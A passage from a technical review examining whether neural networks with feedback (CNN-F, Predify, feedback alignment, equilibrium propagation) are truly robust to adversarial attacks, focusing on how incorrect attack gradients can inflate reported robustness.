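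Some of these networks use feedback during classification to reconstruct the image or its features and correct their initial prediction. Others train a feedback path alongside the forward path, so that each affects what the other learns. Feedback alignment changes only how errors propagate backward during training, so the trained network is an ordinary feedforward classifier.

### Two ways to compute the wrong gradient

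FGSM and PGD use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and in networks with feedback it is easy to compute a different quantity by mistake.

If a network classifies in several rounds, a pixel affects the scores directly and again through the feedback in every later round. Suppose brightening a pixel raises a wrong class's score by 1 in the first forward pass, but feedback then lowers that score by 3. The net effect is −2, so the attacker should darken the pixel. An attacker who differentiates only the first pass will brighten it, which lowers the wrong class's final score, so the measured accuracy under attack will be too high.

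The other mistake is to attack a network using the approximate gradient from its learning rule instead of the exact one. The approximation may be good enough for training but useless for an attack. If it is unrelated to the true gradient, a step along its signs is typically no more effective than white noise of the same size. A white-box attacker has no reason to use the approximation, because anyone who knows the forward weights can compute the exact gradient by backpropagation, whatever rule trained them.

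### Reconstructing features while classifying

Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, introduced CNN-F, a convolutional network with a generative loop:

1. The first layers turn the image into features h, and a forward pass computes the class scores.
2. A backward pass starts from the scores and generates features g through the transposed weights.
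3. The network moves its features part of the way towards the generated ones: h ← h + η(g − h).
4. It classifies the new features, and the loop repeats.

With η = 0.1, a feature that was 2.0 in the forward pass and 1.0 in the backward pass becomes 1.9.

CNN-F uses the same weights in both directions, like bidirectional propagation of errors. But its backward pass also uses a record of which hidden units were active and which position each pooling step selected, so it can generate different features for two images with the same label. Training adds the reconstruction error to the cross-entropy in every round.

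Huang, Gornet and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the forward pass applies Bayes' rule to a matching generative model. Each label's score is then proportional to the inner product of the input and the image generated for that label, plus a term for the units recorded as active. The linear bidirectional network also scored labels by an inner product, μₖ · x, which favoured bright templates. The proof excludes this problem by assuming that all generated images have the same L2 norm. It also assumes that the record of active units is given, but the network derives it from the image under attack, so the theorem does not guarantee robustness.

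They tested CNN-F with two kinds of attack. One used the gradient of the scores from the first pass, and the other, called end-to-end, used the gradient through all the rounds. The end-to-end attack was weaker against a small CNN-F trained on clean images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale pictures of clothing, although it should be stronger because it targets the classifier in use. They explain that the loop contains switching steps without a usable derivative, which the attack had to approximate, and that the unrolled network is several times deeper. They therefore reported the first-pass results, in which CNN-F was more robust than an ordinary network under FGSM and 40 steps of PGD. But the first-pass attack ignores the feedback, so these results may only show that the attack didn't target the classifier in use.

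They also combined CNN-F with adversarial training. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, at ε = 8/255 for a wide residual network and a CNN-F with two rounds of feedback. The SPSA attack estimates gradients from the network's output scores alone, so it doesn't require differentiating through the feedback loop.

| Network | Clean | PGD, first pass | PGD, end-to-end | SPSA, first pass | SPSA, end-to-end |
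|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.09 | 42.31 | 42.31 | 66.61 | 66.61 |
| CNN-F, scores from last round | 78.68 | 48.90 | 49.35 | 68.75 | 51.46 |
| CNN-F, average of all rounds | 80.27 | 48.72 | 55.02 | 71.56 | 58.83 |

CNN-F appears to gain about six points over the ordinary network, but the SPSA results cast doubt on this. PGD lowers the ordinary network's accuracy 24 points further than SPSA does, while the end-to-end version of PGD lowers CNN-F's accuracy only two to four points further. PGD was probably much less effective against CNN-F than it could have been, and with a better gradient it might lower CNN-F's accuracy below 48%.

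The problem is clearer in a version that reconstructed features from an earlier layer. It had 60.48% accuracy under end-to-end PGD but only 46.03% under the first-pass attack, even though that attack uses less information about the network. It led the ordinary network by less than four points. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1, adversarially trained CNN-Fs led by one to two and a half points.

Even if the gain is real, the feedback loop might not be the cause. CNN-F was also trained on clean images and trained to make the features it generates for an attacked image resemble those of the clean one. A network without feedback, trained with comparable extra losses, would be a fairer control.

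### Predictive coding on ImageNet

Predictive coding is a neuroscience theory in which each layer of the brain's visual system predicts the activity of the layer below and uses the prediction error to correct itself. Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (*Predify*, 2021) added this mechanism to two existing ImageNet classifiers, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. They froze the forward weights and trained new feedback layers, without labels, to reconstruct the activity of the layers below.

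To classify an image, the network starts with an ordinary forward pass and then updates the activity eₙ of each block n repeatedly:

eₙ ← β · (forward input) + λ · (prediction from above) + (1 − β − λ) · eₙ − α∇E

Here E is the squared error with which block n reconstructs the activity of the block below. With the default settings of β = 0.8, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the new activity is 80% forward input, 10% prediction and 10% old activity, with a small correction that reduces the reconstruction error.

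The forward weights never change, so comparing the network before and after these updates isolates the effect of feedback. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ImageNet images with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ:

| σ | VGG16, first pass | VGG16, after 15 updates | EfficientNetB0, first pass | EfficientNetB0, after 15 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.63 | 71.47 | 77.29 | 75.35 |
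| 0.5 | 35.61 | 38.59 | 57.66 | 56.24 |
| 0.75 | 16.69 | 18.46 | 37.11 | 41.05 |
| 1.0 | 5.59 | 7.05 | 17.03 | 23.59 |

Feedback helped most under the heaviest noise, where EfficientNetB0 gained 6.6 points, but it lost accuracy on clean images and at σ = 0.5. The reconstructions also moved closer to the clean images, although the feedback layers had never trained on noisy images.

The default settings helped with several kinds of additive noise but did not improve the average across 19 kinds of image corruption. The average improved after Choksi and colleagues tuned the settings on images with Gaussian noise. In a related study of residual networks, feedback always helped when the settings were tuned separately for each kind of noise, but settings that worked for every kind were hard to find. A user who doesn't know what noise to expect may therefore gain little.

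The gains against attacks were also small. Choksi and colleagues tested attacks on 1,000 images that the network classified correctly at every update. The attacker had to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label. On average, attacks succeeded less often after more updates, though the trend sometimes reversed. The researchers say that attacks needed a slightly larger perturbation, and acknowledge that their networks remain far from the best defences.

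A complete gradient attack on these networks must differentiate through every update, including the correction term, which is itself a gradient. If the software treats that term as a constant, the attack misses part of the feedback's effect. We cannot tell from the reported success rates whether this happened. HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the predicted labels, avoids the problem, but the test with it used only 100 images and one network, EfficientNetB0. Mansingh and colleagues add that the attacks on Predify covered very few updates, so the results could be misleading.

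They also point to a 2020 study by Kim and colleagues, whose network combined feedback with competition between neighbouring neurons. It resisted adversarial examples, but these had been made for other networks. LCANets, a related design that also uses such competition, resisted black-box attacks and natural corruptions but was vulnerable to white-box attacks.

### Training both paths together

Predify adds feedback to an already trained classifier, whereas Wen and colleagues (2018) trained the forward and feedback paths of a predictive coding network together to classify images. Choksi and colleagues re-ran the published code and found that much of the benefit came from a weak baseline. Changing the learning rate schedule raised the ordinary forward network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from about 60% to 70%, and adding normalisation layers brought it to an average of 72%, level with the feedback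 network. The feedback network's total reconstruction error also grew over the updates, whereas predictive coding requires it to shrink. The comparison concerns clean accuracy, but a poorly tuned baseline could inflate a robustness result in the same way.

In Toosi and Issa's feedback-feedforward alignment (2023), the forward path learns to classify, the feedback path learns to reconstruct, and each carries the error signals that train the other. Over time, the two sets of weights align but are not exact transposes of each other. An attacker who computed gradients through the learned feedback path would therefore get only an approximation of the true gradient. A sound test needs the exact derivative of the forward path and, if the network also uses feedback to classify, of every round of feedback.

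*Bidirectional predictive coding* (2025) combines classification and generation in a single model, with one energy function trained for both tasks. The model matches or outperforms earlier predictive coding models at supervised classification and at learning without labels. According to the paper, the shared energy function makes the model more robust to out-of-distribution data (inputs unlike the training images), which is different from robustness to adversarial attacks.

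### Feedback alignment

Backpropagation sends errors back through the transposed forward weights. If δ is the error signal at a layer, y the layer's output and φ′ the derivative of its activation function, then

δₗ = φ′(yₗ) ⊙ Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Neuroscientists object that real neurons have no known way to copy forward weights into a separate feedback path, a difficulty known as the weight transport problem. Feedback alignment replaces Wᵀ with a fixed matrix B of random numbers. The forward weights gradually adapt to B, so the random feedback becomes useful for learning. The network doesn't learn to generate anything, and after training it classifies with an ordinary forward pass.

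Akrout (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks without Weight Transport*, trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, with backpropagation and with feedback alignment. He attacked both versions with FGSM and two ten-step iterative attacks, varying ε from 0 to 1. On MNIST, the network trained with feedback alignment kept about 97% accuracy at every ε, while the one trained with backpropagation fell to almost zero. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell with both methods, but more slowly with feedback alignment. Akrout concluded that feedback alignment can provide "actual robustness".

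The MNIST result cannot be an accurate measure of robustness, because accuracy under the worst attack must be zero at ε = 1. Even random changes of size 1 in every pixel would hide most digits, so the attack probably left many pixels unchanged, as happens when the computed gradient is zero.

The apparent robustness comes from the gradient used for the attack. Akrout attacked the feedback alignment network with the gradients of its own learning rule, computed through the random matrices B. He expected these gradients to be too inaccurate for a successful attack, and cited measurements on larger networks in which the weight updates of feedback alignment and backpropagation differed by more than 80 degrees in most layers. Unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions differ by about 90 degrees. His transfer test also shows that the robustness was not real. Adversarial examples made on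 the backpropagation network fooled the feedback alignment network, so the white-box attack had missed examples that existed within the bound. Athalye and colleagues list this as a sign of gradient masking.

In a follow-up, *Benchmarking the Accuracy and Robustness of Feedback Alignment Algorithms*, Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout (2021) trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with several learning rules. Their results support this explanation, because apparent robustness increased as the attacker's gradient became worse. Under FGSM and three versions of PGD, with ε up to 0.1, networks trained with feedback alignment again lost little accuracy. Networks trained with rules that give the feedback weights the same signs as the forward weights lost more. Among these, networks with random feedback magnitudes, which make the gradient noisier, appeared more robust than those with equal magnitudes.

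Square Attack, which uses no gradients, removed the advantage. On 500 test images, none of the alternative rules improved on backpropagation. Feedback alignment was more robust than backpropagation to an attack that changes one to five pixels, but that attack covers a much narrower set of perturbations.

Feedback alignment also reduces clean accuracy. The residual network's error on CIFAR-10 was 8.6% with backpropagation and 32.2% with feedback alignment, using the same optimiser. On ImageNet, an 18-layer network's error was 30.4% with backpropagation and 85.3% with feedback alignment. *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (Akrout, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) presents two ways for the feedback path to learn suitable weights, and networks trained with them learned ImageNet almost as well as with backpropagation. But better feedback weights bring the learning rule's gradient closer to the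 true one, so any protection that came from an inaccurate gradient should shrink as learning improves.

### Equilibrium propagation

Equilibrium propagation changes both how a network learns and how it classifies. Scellier and Bengio introduced it in *Equilibrium Propagation* (2016) for networks whose neurons influence one another until their activity settles. Leaving out pooling and the limits on each neuron's activity, layer n updates its activity sₙ by

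sₙ ← Wₙ sₙ₋₁ + Wₙ₊₁ᵀ sₙ₊₁

Each layer receives signals from below through the weights and from above through the transposed weights. The input stays fixed, so this feedback never generates an image, unlike the backward pass of the 2018 bidirectional networks.

Training has two phases, which *Harnessing uncertainty when learning through Equilibrium Propagation in neural networks* (2025) describes as relaxing into the minima of two energy functions. In the free phase, the network settles without information about the label, and its output is the prediction. In the nudged phase, a term of strength β pulls the output towards the correct label, and the network settles again. Mansingh and colleagues used a version that also nudges in the opposite direction. The weight between neurons i and j then changes in proportion to

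[ (sᵢsⱼ with nudge +β) − (sᵢsⱼ with nudge −β) ] / 2β

If β is 0.1 and the products are 0.30 and 0.26, the result is 0.2, so the connection strengthens. The rule is local because it uses only the activity of the two neurons that the weight connects, and it resembles Hebb's principle.

Mansingh and colleagues expected these networks to be robust because a settled state is an attractor, to which the network returns after a small disturbance. This argument applies to disturbances of the neurons, but an adversarial perturbation changes the input, which stays changed while the network settles. For example, a neuron with the update s ← 0.5s + x settles at s = 2x from any starting value, so an error in the starting value disappears, but raising x by 0.1 moves the settled value by 0.2. Deep equilibrium models, which also classify by finding a fixed point, have the same weakness. Mansingh and colleagues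 report that these models were not robust by themselves and that some evaluations had used inexact gradients.

Their own experiments avoid both gradient mistakes. They differentiated exactly through the settling process instead of using the learning rule's nudges. They also varied the number of updates the attack covered, from 10 to 70. The attack became stronger with more updates and had levelled off by 60, so stopping at 10 would have overstated the network's robustness.

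The network had four convolutional layers and a separate output layer. The table compares it on CIFAR-10 with a similar network trained by backpropagation, a vision transformer, and two networks trained adversarially under L2 bounds. The values are accuracies in per cent, with PGD under L2 bounds and Square Attack at 8/255 in L-infinity:

| Training | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.49 | PGD, ε = 1.0 | Square Attack |
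|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 88 | 15 | 11 | 13 |
| Vision transformer | 85 | 36 | 19 | 15 |
| Equilibrium propagation | 88 | 44 | 15 | 47 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.5 | 82 | 71 | 35 | 50 |
| Adversarial, ε = 1.0 | 74 | 72 | 52 | 55 |

Equilibrium propagation gave a large gain over backpropagation at ε = 0.49 without losing clean accuracy, but it was 27 points behind adversarial training. At ε = 1.0, most of the gain disappeared. Mansingh and colleagues still call its robustness comparable to that of adversarial training. Their averages over several attacks and strengths were 58% for equilibrium propagation, 43% for backpropagation and about 60% for adversarial training. These averages include very weak attacks, which most of the networks resist.

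The results under AutoAttack are less favourable to equilibrium propagation. On CIFAR-100, the network trained with it kept 51% accuracy at 1/255, against 38% for the one trained with backpropagation, but at 8/255 it no longer had an advantage (6% against 7%). The published CIFAR-10 results for AutoAttack are unreliable. All four accuracies under attack for equilibrium propagation are identical to those under L2 PGD, although the attack, norm and bounds all differ, which looks like a copying error.

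The results for the controls are also inconsistent. The network trained adversarially at ε = 1.0 has 74% accuracy on clean images but 78% under AutoAttack at 1/255. Accuracy under attack cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same images, so the two figures must come from different images or settings. The large differences in the table are probably still reliable, but the small ones may not be.

The results on natural corruptions are more favourable. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the network trained with equilibrium propagation was more accurate than all the other networks for every kind of corruption except changes in contrast. Neither it nor the backpropagation network was trained on such corruptions. The results are averages over five training runs.

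It is unclear whether the learning rule or the feedback explains the difference in robustness. The backpropagation network had no feedback during classification, and it used batch normalisation after each convolutional layer, which the settling network's energy function does not include. Training the settling network with backpropagation through its updates would separate the two explanations. If it were equally robust, the feedback would be responsible and the local learning rule would be unnecessary.
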